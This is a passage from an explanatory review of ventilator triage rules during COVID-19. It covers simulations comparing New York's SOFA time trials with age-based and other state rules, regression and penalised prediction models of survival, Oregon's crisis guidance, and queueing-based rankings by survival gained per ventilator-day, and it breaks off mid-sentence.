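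The share of patients in the blue group rises because the rule requires improvement, and these patients improved slowly. Their median time on a ventilator was 10.2 days, compared with 1.9 days in the pre-pandemic records of Wunsch and colleagues. In those earlier records, the same checks put only 4.7% of patients in the blue group at 48 hours and 28.3% at 120 hours. Moving the first check from day 2 to day 5 raised the number of survivors in the COVID-19 simulation by 49%.

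Survival among blue patients instead rises because many of the patients who were going to die had already died or lost their ventilators by day 7. Of the 49 blue patients on that day, 42 had a SOFA score below 7 that was not improving. These patients were stable but needed more time, and 79% of them lived.

Neither exercise limited the number of ventilators, so neither could follow a machine from one patient to the next. Walsh and colleagues limited the supply in their 2023 simulation, which used the same New York system. Rationing began on 31 March 2020, when demand passed 250 ventilators, and lasted 15 days on average over 10,000 replays. In that period 674 patients were on ventilators, and 279 of them actually survived. In an average replay, 164 of the 674, nearly one in four, lost a ventilator or never got one, with as many as 29 on the worst day.

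In the simulation, New York's rule withdrew ventilators from patients of whom 44.4% had survived in reality, and gave them to newly intubated patients of whom 34.8% had survived. The rule is meant to save the most lives, but on these figures it moved ventilators towards patients who were less likely to live. With only about 160 patients in each group, the difference could be due to chance (P = .06). But if the rule worked as intended, the recipients would have survived clearly more often, and the simulation shows no sign of that.

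### Why nearly all the rationing came after a time trial

On average, only about ten patients in each replay were refused a ventilator at the start, while another 154 lost one they already had. Patients whose time trial had ended accounted for 94.8% of all rationing.

Part of the reason is that every ventilator was already in use when rationing began, so a new patient could get one only when another patient recovered, died or gave it up. New patients also rarely had the lowest priority, and only 49 of the 454 the simulation sorted on arrival were blue. But a patient already on a ventilator could become blue by failing to improve. On any given day, blue patients were using between a quarter and a third of the ventilators, and the simulation took all the ventilators it needed from them.

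The blue group mixed very different patients. Of those who lost a ventilator, 45.5% had been on it for at least a week and had either a score of 8 to 11 or a lower score that was not improving. In reality, 60.6% of these patients had survived. New arrivals did much worse, with survival of 40.2% in the red group, 31.1% in the yellow group and 22.5% in the blue group. A lottery among blue patients could therefore take a ventilator from someone with a 60% chance of survival and give it to someone with a 40% chance.

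Walsh and colleagues tested a revised rule that ranks blue patients by their score on the day instead of drawing lots among all of them. Patients whose score is above 11 after a time trial are the first to go without a ventilator. New patients with a score above 11 and patients who score 8 to 11 after a trial are next, and patients with a low score who have stopped improving are last. Of the patients who would have gone without a ventilator under the revised rule, 25.3% actually survived, compared with 44.4% under the original rule.

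The revised rule took ventilators from or refused them to more people than the original, 188 instead of 164. The original lottery leaves some ventilators with patients who are about to die, and those machines become free without being withdrawn. The revised rule takes them away before the patients die. It still led to fewer excess deaths, about 47 compared with 73 under the original rule. Excess deaths are the people who went without a ventilator but had survived in reality, since everyone else keeps their real outcome.

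The team devised the revision after an analysis of much the same patients had shown which blue patients tended to live, so it would probably do somewhat less well in another hospital. Under the revision, the same 81 patients lost their ventilators in every replay, whereas the original lottery gave most blue patients some chance of keeping theirs.

The 2023 simulation compared New York's rule only with its own revision, so it can't show whether either saves more lives than having no ranking. A separate simulation of patients at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, compared the state's rule with first-come-first-served.

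### Age bands against organ failure

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared six rules for choosing between patients, using data from 3,707 ventilated admissions to three hospitals around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. Two-thirds of these patients did not have COVID-19. The simulation repeatedly drew twenty patients, sorted them into pairs and applied each rule to decide who in each pair got a ventilator. It did not reassess patients.

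The team tested a lottery, the New York, Maryland and Colorado rules, an age rule that put patients in ten-year bands and favoured the younger bands, and a raw SOFA rule that used the full score. Their version of Colorado's rule scored chronic illness with an index that also counts age. The table gives the results with one ventilator for every two patients. Without a shortage, 72.6% of patients survived.

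| Rule | Survived | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery | Life-years saved per 1,000 patients | Black patients given a ventilator | Hispanic patients given a ventilator | White patients given a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 36.3% | 0 | 0 | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Age bands | 39.2% | 29.1 | 3,419 | 59.8% | 64.8% | 46.6% |
| Colorado | 38.9% | 26.3 | 2,681 | 56.5% | 60.1% | 47.8% |
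| Raw SOFA | 38.0% | 16.6 | 842 | 51.8% | 55.2% | 49.7% |
| New York | 37.6% | 13.1 | 409 | 50.4% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Maryland | 37.1% | 8.5 | 423 | 50.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Age bands saved the most lives, more than twice as many as New York's rule, and Colorado's rule, the other one that counts age, came close behind. Herington and colleagues found no trade-off between saving lives and saving life-years, although critics of age-based triage often assume that it saves fewer people who each have longer to live. The result for life-years is less surprising than the result for lives, because the team calculated life-years from national life tables, in which a younger survivor always has more years left to live.

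Results for pairs of patients can be converted to an AUC, as in Jezmir and colleagues' simulation. A thousand patients make 500 pairs, and at this survival rate about 40% of them, or 199, contain one patient who lived and one who died. A lottery picks the survivor in half of those 199, so a perfect rule would save about 100 more lives than a lottery. Age bands saved 29 more than a lottery, so they picked the survivor in about 65% of those pairs, for an AUC of 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.58 for raw SOFA and 0.57 for New York's bands, close to what researchers found when they tested SOFA directly on ventilated patients.

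Herington and colleagues suggest that ties explain why the New York and Maryland rules did poorly. Ties explain some of the gap, because 86% of Rochester patients scored 7 or less and New York's rule left about three-quarters of pairs to a lottery. But the choice of measure seems to matter more than the number of levels. Raw SOFA, with 23 levels, saved only 3.5 more lives per thousand than New York's three bands, while the eight age bands saved 12.5 more than raw SOFA.

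Maryland's points for chronic illness may have done harm. In the same records, patients with higher scores for chronic illness had slightly better odds of survival after the researchers adjusted for age and SOFA. A rule that gives these patients lower priority would therefore sometimes refuse a ventilator to the patient more likely to live. However, the researchers built this part of the rule from diagnosis codes, and a doctor's judgement of who is likely to die within a year might work better.

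The choice of rule matters most when there are ventilators for about half the patients. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only about five more lives per thousand than a lottery and 2.9 more than New York's rule. Herington and colleagues conclude that in a mild shortage a rule's simplicity, transparency and public acceptance may be decisive.

The method makes the results look more precise than they are. The published interval for survival under age bands, 39.17% to 39.21%, is narrow because it reflects only the luck of the random draws, averaged over 1,000 replays of the same 3,707 admissions. The interval for survival without a shortage is wider, from 70.8% to 74.2%, because it reflects which patients happened to be in the records. Differences as small as the one between New York and raw SOFA might not appear in another hospital.

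Age also had an advantage in *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a similar simulation on 998 ventilated COVID-19 patients in three Chicago-area healthcare settings between March 2020 and February 2021. With one ventilator for every two patients, 31.1% survived under a lottery, 32.9% under SOFA bands and 33.5% under a rule that combined SOFA, chronic illness and an age tiebreaker. Giving the ventilator to the youngest raised survival to 34.7%, which is 36 more lives saved per thousand patients than under the lottery. The same conversion again gives an AUC of about 0.65.

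This gain comes with far fewer survivors among older patients. Under the lottery in Chicago, 24% of patients aged 80 or over survived, so roughly half would have lived with a guaranteed ventilator. Under the youngest-first rule, 2.6% survived, while survival among patients under 40 rose from 40% to 76%. A rule that combined SOFA with chronic illness and used age only to break ties had a less drastic effect, with 19% of the oldest group and 53% of the youngest surviving, but it saved only two-thirds as many additional lives.

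The results for race differed between the two cities. In Rochester every rule except the lottery gave ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients at least slightly more often than to white patients. In Chicago Black patients were less likely than average to get a ventilator under SOFA bands, and 29% survived, compared with 33% overall. The main difference between the cities was in SOFA scores, which averaged 9.2 for Black patients and 7.5 for white patients in Chicago, but 3.5 and 3.7 in Rochester. Herington and colleagues suspect that their own records don't represent Rochester's Black and Hispanic residents, because the city's two large hospital systems attract different patients. Favouring younger patients gave more ventilators to Hispanic patients in both cities, because they were younger on average.

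### Eight rules on the same patients

The Rochester and Chicago simulations compare many rules but leave out the time trials. The 2023 New York simulation includes them but covers only one rule and its revision. In May 2026 Walsh and colleagues published the design of a simulation meant to compare many rules with the time trials included. It runs eight strategies on the same surge: a lottery, first-come-first-served, New York's rule, the revised New York rule, and the rules of Saskatchewan, Maryland, Pittsburgh and the University of California.

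The records cover 2,365 patients who were on ventilators in the New York system between March and the end of June 2020. At 10 a.m. each day, the program applies the rule to everyone who needs a ventilator. Ventilators that become free later that day are not reassigned until the next morning. The exception is first-come-first-served, which follows the real order of intubation and lets patients keep their ventilators until they recover, die or move to a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Rationing ends after two consecutive days with ventilators to spare.

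Most of the extra work went into the rules that count chronic illness and occupation. A researcher read patients' charts to check, for example, whether a heart condition was severe enough to count under Pittsburgh's rule. Some criteria were impossible to apply even with the full chart and unlimited time, including New York's exclusion for irreversible low blood pressure and the estimates of each patient's risk of death that replaced SOFA in Pittsburgh's rule in 2021. A triage officer in a crisis would have less information and far less time.

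The team has run each strategy 10,000 times and plans to report how many patients survive under each, how many lose a ventilator and whether the losses fall unevenly. The 2026 paper does not include these results, which the team said it would publish separately. They do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Until they are, no published study has compared these official rules, including their time trials, on the same patients.

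For each strategy, the team averages only the 95% of replays with the shortest crises. Leaving out the longest ones might make a rule that occasionally allows a very long shortage look better than it is, so the results will be easier to judge if the team also reports the full set.

### What the simulations take for granted

All these simulations count a patient who goes without a ventilator as dead. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, which compares a priority score with a lottery in Boston, does the same. Bhavani and colleagues tested the assumption by supposing that 10% of refused patients would survive, and their results held. But the test could hardly have failed, because every rule in their simulation refuses half the patients, so a flat 10% adds the same five percentage points to each rule's survival rate and leaves their order unchanged.

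The 2026 simulation runs a similar check, in which patients who survived in reality but lose a ventilator in the replay die 70% or 90% of the time instead of always. This reduces every rule's excess deaths by the same proportion, so it can narrow the gaps between rules but not change their order. The order could change only if some kinds of patient survived without a ventilator much more often than others, which is plausible. Someone who has been stable on a ventilator for ten days with a low SOFA score may be much closer to breathing unaided than a new arrival in severe distress. If so, the 2023 simulation overstates the deaths caused by taking ventilators from stable, long-stay patients, who account for much of the 44.4%.

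Missing SOFA components, which the simulations count as normal, are a bigger problem. In the 2023 simulation, 30.7% of the patients the rule put in the red group on arrival lacked three or more of the six components. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the blue group. Red patients survived significantly more often than yellow ones only after Walsh and colleagues excluded patients with that many gaps. Incomplete records therefore explain some of the New York rule's poor performance. A real triage officer would also face gaps, but perhaps fewer if hospitals ordered the missing tests because a ventilator depended on them.

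Missing measurements also affect the time trials, which depend on changes in the score. Suppose staff don't measure a patient's bilirubin on the first day, so the liver scores 0, and two days later a test shows a level of 3.0, which scores 2. The total rises by two points, and the patient is reclassified as blue even though their condition hasn't changed. If staff measured bilirubin the first time but not the second, the same patient would seem to improve. In the 2023 simulation, 47.3% of the patients who lost a ventilator did so because their score had worsened, and Walsh and colleagues could not tell how many of those changes were real.

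The simulations also assume that patients would have had the same outcomes under rationing. The deaths in the New York records happened while the system was caring for far more ventilated patients than it was built for. Capping the number at 250 would have eased the pressure on staff, and some of the patients who kept their ventilators might have done better. Accounting for this effect would make any form of rationing look less harmful, but no one has tried to estimate it.

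Most of what is known about New York's time trials comes from one city in the spring of 2020. About 41% of the patients in the 2023 simulation survived, compared with 62% in Chicago and 73% in Rochester, where the records run into 2021. Only 55% of the New York patients received steroids, which became standard treatment for ventilated COVID-19 patients that summer. A treatment that speeds recovery would let more patients pass the 48-hour check, and if a disease killed faster than COVID-19, the later checks would penalise fewer stable patients. Whether the time trials would again take ventilators from the patients most likely to live therefore depends on how quickly patients recover or die from the next disease.

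## Predicting survival and time on a ventilator by regression

SOFA counts a point for the kidneys the same as a point for the liver, but nobody derived that equal weighting from patients' outcomes. Regression replaces the fixed points with weights estimated from the records of patients who lived and patients who died. In simulation, New York's triage rule took ventilators away from the people most likely to live, and better predictions might keep a rule from doing that.

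### From a weighted sum to a probability

Logistic regression is the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as death in hospital, from several measurements. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the products to a starting value (the intercept) and converts the total, z, into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the measurements, the b's are the weights and e is about 2.718. The conversion is necessary because z can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 50%, a z of 2 gives 88% and a z of −2 gives 12%.

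This example uses the patient whose SOFA score was 7, with an oxygen ratio of 90, platelets of 120 and creatinine of 1.5, and assumes an age of 60. The weights below are invented, and a real model would use more measurements.

| Measurement | Patient's value | Invented weight | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −4.00 |
| Age | 60 years | 0.05 per year | +3.00 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL | 0.5 per mg/dL | +0.75 |
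| Oxygen ratio | 90 mmHg | −0.005 per mmHg | −0.45 |
| Platelets | 120 thousand per microlitre | −0.002 per thousand | −0.24 |
| Total (z) | | | −0.94 |

A z of −0.94 gives a 28% risk of death. If creatinine rises to 2.1, the risk becomes 35%. If the oxygen ratio falls from 90 to 60 instead, the risk rises to 31%, although the SOFA score stays at 7. With the original test results, the risk would be 13% for a 40-year-old and 39% for a 70-year-old.

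Researchers estimate real weights from records that show who died. Any set of weights gives each patient a predicted probability of death, p. The log-likelihood measures how well these probabilities fit what happened. It adds up ln(p) for every patient who died and ln(1 − p) for every patient who lived. For the 60-year-old, death would add −1.27 to the total and survival −0.33, so the total is lower when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights with the highest total.

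### What regression adds to SOFA

Sherak and colleagues put age and SOFA into separate regressions. A regression on a single measurement keeps patients in the same order as long as risk rises with the measurement, so the AUC is the same as for the raw score. Converting the score to a probability helps with calibration, because it attaches a death rate to each score. Discrimination improves only when a model combines several measurements or uses more of the information in each one.

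SOFA throws much of that information away. A creatinine of 2.0 and a creatinine of 3.4 both score 2 points, while a rise from 1.9 to 2.0 adds a whole point. With the invented weights, going from 2.0 to 3.4 doubles the odds of death and going from 1.9 to 2.0 raises them by about 5%. (The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival.)

Regression also makes it easy to add predictors that SOFA leaves out, such as age. Hermsen and colleagues' score amounts to a regression on age and SOFA, rescaled so that each SOFA point adds 1 to the score.

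Giving each measurement a single straight-line weight is still crude, because it assumes that each extra unit does the same harm. A spline relaxes this assumption by joining several line or curve segments whose slopes can differ. Suppose each unit of creatinine up to 4 adds 0.5 to z and each unit beyond 4 adds only 0.1. A creatinine of 6 then adds 2.2 to z instead of 3.0. That might suit patients on long-term dialysis, whose creatinine is always high. But every bend adds another weight to estimate, and the records may not include enough patients to estimate it well.

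### Why the weights need a penalty

Suppose a model is trained on 200 patients, of whom only six have platelets below 50, and all six happened to die. If the model has a separate term for platelets below 50, ordinary regression will push that term's weight towards infinity, because any larger weight fits the six deaths slightly better. Because of those six patients, the next patient with low platelets gets a predicted risk of death of almost 100% and goes to the back of the queue.

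A regression model is overfitted when its weights reflect chance patterns in the training records as well as lasting ones. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, explain that overfitting makes predictions for new patients too close to 0 for those at low risk and too close to 1 for those at high risk. The problem grows with the number of candidate measurements and shrinks with the number of patients.

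Regularised (or penalised) regression subtracts a charge for large weights. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the researchers maximise

log-likelihood − λ × penalty

The penalty has two common forms:

lasso: |b₁| + |b₂| + …

ridge: b₁² + b₂² + …

The penalty does not apply to the intercept. Researchers normally put the measurements on a common scale first, since otherwise the penalty would depend on whether a laboratory reports in milligrams or micromoles. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the result is ordinary regression, and as λ grows the weights shrink and the predictions move towards the average death rate. The elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties.

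The penalty is particularly useful when measurements overlap. Creatinine and urea both build up when the kidneys fail, so the records may show clearly that the two weights should add up to about 0.6 and show almost nothing about how to divide the 0.6 between them. These three pairs of weights would fit nearly equally well:

| Weights on creatinine and urea | Lasso penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
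| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.6 and −2.0 | 4.6 | 10.76 |

Ordinary regression can easily produce the third pair of weights, which would treat a high urea as a good sign. Both penalties rule it out. Ridge tends to split the weight equally. Lasso's penalty is the same for the first two pairs, so a tiny difference in fit decides between them, and lasso often drops one measurement. *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings* describes the same contrast between grouping overlapping predictors and selecting among them.

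A lasso model is attractive for triage because it uses a short list of measurements, which staff can collect and explain. But when two measurements carry similar information, which one the model keeps may depend on chance differences in the sample. A doctor could truthfully tell a family that creatinine counted against their relative, even if the same method would have picked urea from another hospital's records.

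### How far a penalty helps with few patients

Statisticians disagree about how well penalised regression can make up for a small data set. *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* recommends it when there are fewer than ten events (deaths, for example) for each predictor. Riley and colleagues worry that researchers take such advice as permission to build a model from a data set of any size.

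Their objection concerns λ, which researchers have to estimate from the same records as the weights, usually by cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the patients into five groups, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, repeat until each group has served as the test, and keep the λ that predicts best. With few patients, a different split or sample can produce a very different λ.

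Riley's team showed the size of the problem with a simpler relative of the penalty, a single factor that multiplies every weight. A factor of 0.8, for example, cuts every weight by a fifth. For a model that predicted blood pressure from seven measurements in 262 patients, the best estimate of the factor was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With only 50 of those patients, the estimate was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, a range that extends from cutting the weights by more than half to raising them by a fifth.

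The team also simulated 500 data sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 patients, with 20 measurements per patient, 15 of them noise. They fitted models with and without penalties and tested each one on 5,000 new simulated patients. Penalties improved predictions on average but could still leave a model badly miscalibrated in a particular data set, and they were "more unreliable when needed most".

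The two positions are compatible, because a penalty is better than none, but a hospital that fits one model to one small data set cannot know whether it was lucky. Many COVID-19 data sets were in the risky range. Statisticians judge this by counting the rarer outcome, and only 65 patients survived in the sample of 205 from three New York City hospitals. A model with 20 measurements would have about three survivors for each weight, close to 2.5, the lowest ratio that Riley's team simulated.

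### How COVID-19 prediction models held up

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the published models and was updated as more appeared. The first version, in April 2020, covered 31 models. The reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias, meaning that the reported accuracy was probably too high. By the 2022 update they had assessed 606 prognostic models and tests of such models, rating 545 at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. The most common faults were too few patients (408 cases) and poor or incomplete checks of performance (338).

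Reviewers of prediction models generally use a checklist called PROBAST, which has 20 questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. One fault Wynants and colleagues found in the early models was that they left out patients whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended. Suppose 100 patients go onto ventilators, and by the last day 30 have died, 30 have gone home and 40 are still in hospital. Leaving out the 40 gives a death rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. In a surge, with patients on ventilators for weeks, the excluded group is large and consists of those who take longest to recover or die.

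The strongest check is external validation, which tests a finished model on patients from another place or time. Of the 606 entries in the 2022 review, 225 were external validations. Among the studies at low risk of bias, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 for newly developed models and from 0.56 to 0.78 for external validations. The ranges come from different models and patients, so the gap does not measure how much any one model's AUC fell, but it is a good reason to distrust an AUC that comes only from the hospital that built the model. Most of the models also covered wider groups than ventilated patients, and AUCs tend to be higher in wider groups.

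Missing measurements limit external validation too. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19* reviews published rules but tests only those whose measurements one hospital had recorded, using data on 444 adults admitted there between February and May 2020. A triage officer would face the same limit, since a model that needs an unusual blood test can't be used where nobody orders that test.

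A model can also go out of date. Ventilated patients in New York City in spring 2020 survived much less often than those in the Rochester records, so a model trained on the New York patients would probably predict too many deaths in Rochester. The simplest repair is to change the intercept until the average prediction matches the local death rate. A rule that only ranks patients doesn't need this repair, because changing the intercept leaves their order unchanged. But a rule with a cut-off, such as refusing anyone with less than a 20% chance of survival, would refuse too many patients until someone corrected the intercept.

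### The Oregon models and what the state adopted

Oregon considered models of this sort while rewriting its crisis guidance. An advisory committee of clinicians, disability advocates and community representatives began meeting in May 2022. According to the Oregon Health Authority, committee members most often recommended prognosis for hospital survival as a criterion. The committee held its final meeting in June 2023 without agreeing on recommendations, according to the agency's *Crisis Care Guidance* page, and the state then wrote its own draft.

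Parker, who had worked on the Chicago simulation, and Lyons, one of Hermsen's co-authors, presented their work on 5 September 2024, during the public comment period on that draft. The state lists the session among the committee's meetings. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Simulating Crisis Standards of Care*, Parker's project at the University of Chicago was to simulate published crisis standards and test "novel equity-promoting alternatives" to them.

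Their models took the worst value for each organ over 48 hours and entered the values as splines instead of converting them to points, as SOFA does. They compared the models with SOFA tiers on discrimination, then simulated who would receive care under each. In the St Louis hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied, New York's SOFA tiers did little better than chance, so almost any model with some predictive power would beat them there. Beating SOFA tiers is therefore weak evidence that a model is good enough to decide who gets a ventilator.

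The presentation also covered "equitable chances", a lottery that gives people from disadvantaged places better odds, which the Oregon Resource Allocation Advisory Committee had considered in 2023. Suppose three patients with the same prognosis need one ventilator. An ordinary lottery gives each a one-in-three chance. If they are weighted 3, 2 and 1 by the deprivation of their neighbourhoods (again invented numbers), their chances become one in two, one in three and one in six.

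Under Oregon's final 2024 guidance, a triage team rather than a predictive model individually assesses each patient's prospects of surviving the hospital stay, and a lottery ("equitable chances") breaks ties. The Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* notes that some commenters worried about the lack of a "triage tool". The guidance mentions triage scoring systems only in a section on future innovation, and the state says it will revise the document as research develops.

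The public comments changed the details. Under the final version, hospitals should not routinely use the Glasgow Coma Scale, one of SOFA's six components, to estimate survival, because it predicts death in hospital poorly and can discriminate against disabled people. The lottery now uses national percentiles of the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by disadvantage, instead of rankings within Oregon, because Oregon hospitals would also treat patients from other states. Commenters also asked how the lottery would treat homeless patients and who would run the calculation during a crisis.

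A regression model produces hardly any ties, so a tiebreaker would rarely be used. One patient may have a predicted survival chance of 71.6% and another 71.9%, a difference far smaller than the model's error. Under strict ranking, the second patient would get the ventilator without a lottery. To keep the lottery, the state would have to group the probabilities into bands, and the width of the bands would determine how often disadvantage affects who gets a ventilator. Wide bands would bring back the crude groups that made New York's rule perform poorly. The *Public Input Summary* does not mention this choice, but any state that wanted both a model and a weighted lottery would have to make it.

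Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance, but they must explain their triage decisions. Under a state rule, which the Oregon Health Authority's *Permanent Administrative Order PH 16-2026* (2026) amended slightly from 1 February 2026, a hospital making triage decisions must tell the state and the public within 24 hours and post its standard online in the county's five most common languages. It must also tell each patient or their representative the outcome and how staff reached it, and give them a copy of the standard. A hospital could use a regression model under this rule, but staff would have to be able to explain how it led to the decision.

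### Time on a ventilator

A triage rule might use predictions of time on a ventilator as well as survival, because a ventilator that one patient needs for 20 days could serve two patients who need it for ten days each. Researchers at Columbia University have built triage rules on forecasts of both. Time on a ventilator is harder to predict than survival.

A patient who comes off a ventilator after four days may have recovered or died, and a regression on the number of days treats the two outcomes alike. Serious illness can therefore lengthen or shorten the time on a ventilator. Suppose patient A has a 70% chance of recovering after six days and a 30% chance of dying after four, while patient B has a 30% chance of recovering after 12 days and a 70% chance of dying after three. Their expected times are 5.4 and 5.7 days, although A is more than twice as likely to survive.

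Expected time on a ventilator is the right figure for estimating how many machines will be free, since a patient who later dies occupies a machine just as a survivor does. But a model that predicts this average directly has to find measurements that predict a mixture of fast deaths and slow recoveries. It is usually better to treat death and recovery as competing events, estimate the chance of each for every day, and calculate the expected time from those chances. Patients still on a ventilator when the records end can then count for the days observed, instead of being dropped.

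Time on a ventilator also depends on decisions that blood tests don't measure. Doctors differ in how soon they try to take a patient off, and families decide at different points to stop treatment, so a model trained in one hospital partly predicts that hospital's practices.

The evidence from acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the severe lung inflammation that put many COVID-19 patients on ventilators, is not encouraging. Villar, González-Martín and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients with moderate or severe ARDS would need a ventilator for more than 14 days. They trained and tested models on 920 patients, using measurements taken at diagnosis, 24 hours later and 72 hours later, and kept another 253 patients for external validation. They compared logistic regression with three machine-learning methods: a small neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision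 trees) and a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates two groups). The neural network predicted best, using the 72-hour data, but its AUC was only 0.71.

Even that figure overstates what a triage officer could do. The study included only patients who had been on a ventilator for at least three days, which excludes the quickest deaths and recoveries, and nobody knows at intubation who will still be on a ventilator by then. Data from 72 hours could inform a reassessment but not the first decision. A hospital also cannot tell from a yes-or-no prediction about 14 days whether to expect 15 days or 40.

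### Survival without a ventilator

Neither predicted survival nor predicted time on a ventilator measures how much the ventilator helps a patient. The benefit is the chance of survival with a ventilator minus the chance without one, and a model trained only on ventilated patients estimates only the chance with one.

The gap does not close with more data of the same kind. Let V be 1 for a patient who gets a ventilator and 0 for one who doesn't, and let x be a single measurement, such as age. A model of the benefit would look like this:

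z = b₀ + b₁x + c₀V + c₁xV

V is 1 for everyone in the records, so the equation reduces to z = (b₀ + c₀) + (b₁ + c₁)x. The records are enough to estimate the two sums in brackets, but not b₀ and b₁ separately, which are needed to calculate the risk when V is 0. More records of ventilated patients would make the estimates of the sums more precise, but would still not separate b₀ from c₀ or b₁ from c₁.

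Adding patients who never had a ventilator supplies the missing zeros but introduces a different error. In the Detroit records, 53 of the 111 patients put on a ventilator died, compared with 17 of the 209 who were not. A simple regression on those records would estimate that ventilators cut survival from 92% to 52%, which would imply that the best policy is to use none.

This is because doctors gave ventilators to the sicker patients. Adjusting for age and test results would remove some of the error, but doctors also act on signs that aren't in the records, such as how exhausted a patient looks.

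Random assignment solves this because the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* covers how to fit models of benefit to data from these trials. No ethics committee would approve a trial that withheld ventilators at random from patients who needed them, so the data for a ventilator model will have to come from other sources.

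Most researchers assume that nobody survives without a ventilator. The benefit of a ventilator then equals the chance of survival with one, so a triage rule needs only a survival model. The assumption is close to the truth for a patient in complete respiratory failure, but it is weakest for the patients whom a survival model ranks highest. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of survival with a ventilator and 60% without, and another has 60% with and 5% without. Ranking by survival gives the ventilator to the first patient, and the expected number of survivors among the two is 0.95. Giving it to the second patient raises that number to 1.20.

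How often such pairs would occur depends on how early doctors intubate. If they wait until a patient can no longer breathe unaided, few patients would have a 60% chance of surviving without a ventilator, but if they intubate early, many could. Oregon's rule would produce some relevant evidence if the state ever rationed ventilators, since hospitals must document the triage priority and clinical outcome of every patient, including those refused. But the refused patients would be the ones staff had judged least likely to live, so their deaths would show little about how a patient with good prospects would fare without a ventilator.

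## Ranking patients by survival gained per day of ventilator use

A hospital that can predict each patient's chance of survival and time on a ventilator still has to combine the two predictions into one ranking. The two often lead to different rankings. A patient with a good chance of survival may need the ventilator for three weeks, while others with a worse chance need it for one.

In *Rationing scarce healthcare capacity*, Anderson, Aydinliyim and colleagues (2023) trained machine-learning models on the inpatient records of COVID-19 patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York and an affiliated community health centre. The models predicted each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would occupy a ventilator, and the team divided the first by the second. They fed the predictions and their uncertainties into a model of a queue in which some patients die waiting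 for a ventilator, then compared three ways of ordering the queue.

### SOFA-P, ISP and ISP-LU

SOFA-based priority (SOFA-P) puts patients with sufficiently low SOFA scores first, and of the three it is closest to existing state rules. Incremental survival probability (ISP) ranks patients by how much the ventilator improves their predicted chance of survival. The third rule, ISP-LU, divides that gain by the length of use:

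ISP = chance of survival with a ventilator − chance without one

ISP-LU = ISP / expected days on the ventilator

The patients below are invented. The example assumes that nobody survives without a ventilator and sets SOFA-P's cut-off at 7, the limit of New York's top group.

| Patient | SOFA score | Chance of survival | Expected days | Survivors per 100 ventilator-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 70% | 20 | 3.5 |
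| B | 9 | 50% | 7 | 7.1 |
| C | 5 | 60% | 15 | 4.0 |

Under SOFA-P, the ventilator goes to C, the only patient under the cut-off. Under ISP it goes to A, and under ISP-LU it goes to B. B might be the right choice because more patients like B would survive for the same amount of ventilator use. Over 140 days, one ventilator could treat seven patients like A, of whom 4.9 would survive on average, or 20 patients like B, of whom ten would survive on average.

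In the Columbia queue, ISP-LU led to more expected survivors than either of the other rules and lowered the risk of dying while waiting. Both results make sense because shorter stays free ventilators sooner, so other patients wait less.

However, SOFA-P is a weak baseline. When Wunsch and colleagues applied New York's cut-offs to ventilated patients from before the pandemic, 77.1% fell into the top group, so most patients would be tied. As Anderson defines it, SOFA-P also only sorts patients by score and omits the time trials, which caused nearly all the rationing in the 2023 simulation of New York's full rule. Outperforming SOFA-P therefore does not show how ISP-LU would compare with the official rule as written.

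Records of ventilated patients cannot show the chance of survival without a ventilator, which is the second term in ISP. Better data exist for intensive-care beds. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) uses data on 13,011 patients whom 48 British hospitals assessed for intensive care in 2010 and 2011. Only 27.3% of them arrived when a bed was free, and the paper estimates 90-day survival under several priority rules. Without such data for ventilators, ranking by ISP would in practice become ranking by predicted survival.

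### Value times speed

Dividing by length of use comes from the c-mu rule in queueing theory. Suppose one server handles several kinds of job. Each waiting job costs c per hour, and the server can complete an average of μ (mu) jobs of that kind per hour, so μ is 1/6 for jobs that take six hours on average. As Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule*, the total cost is lowest if the server always works on the job with the highest c × μ.

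For example, one job takes six hours and another takes two, and until they are finished they cost 3 and 2 an hour. Dividing each hourly cost by the job's length gives 0.5 and 1. Doing the long job first costs 18 for that job and 16 for the short one, which finishes at hour eight, for a total of 34. Doing the short job first costs 4 for that job and 24 for the long one, for a total of 28. The short job should go first because it delays the other by only two hours.

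This rule assumes that every job waits until the server reaches it. Patients who need a ventilator may die first. Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2023), in *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime*, handle the same problem in a telephone call centre, where callers hang up. They write the hourly cost of a waiting caller as

c = h + θp

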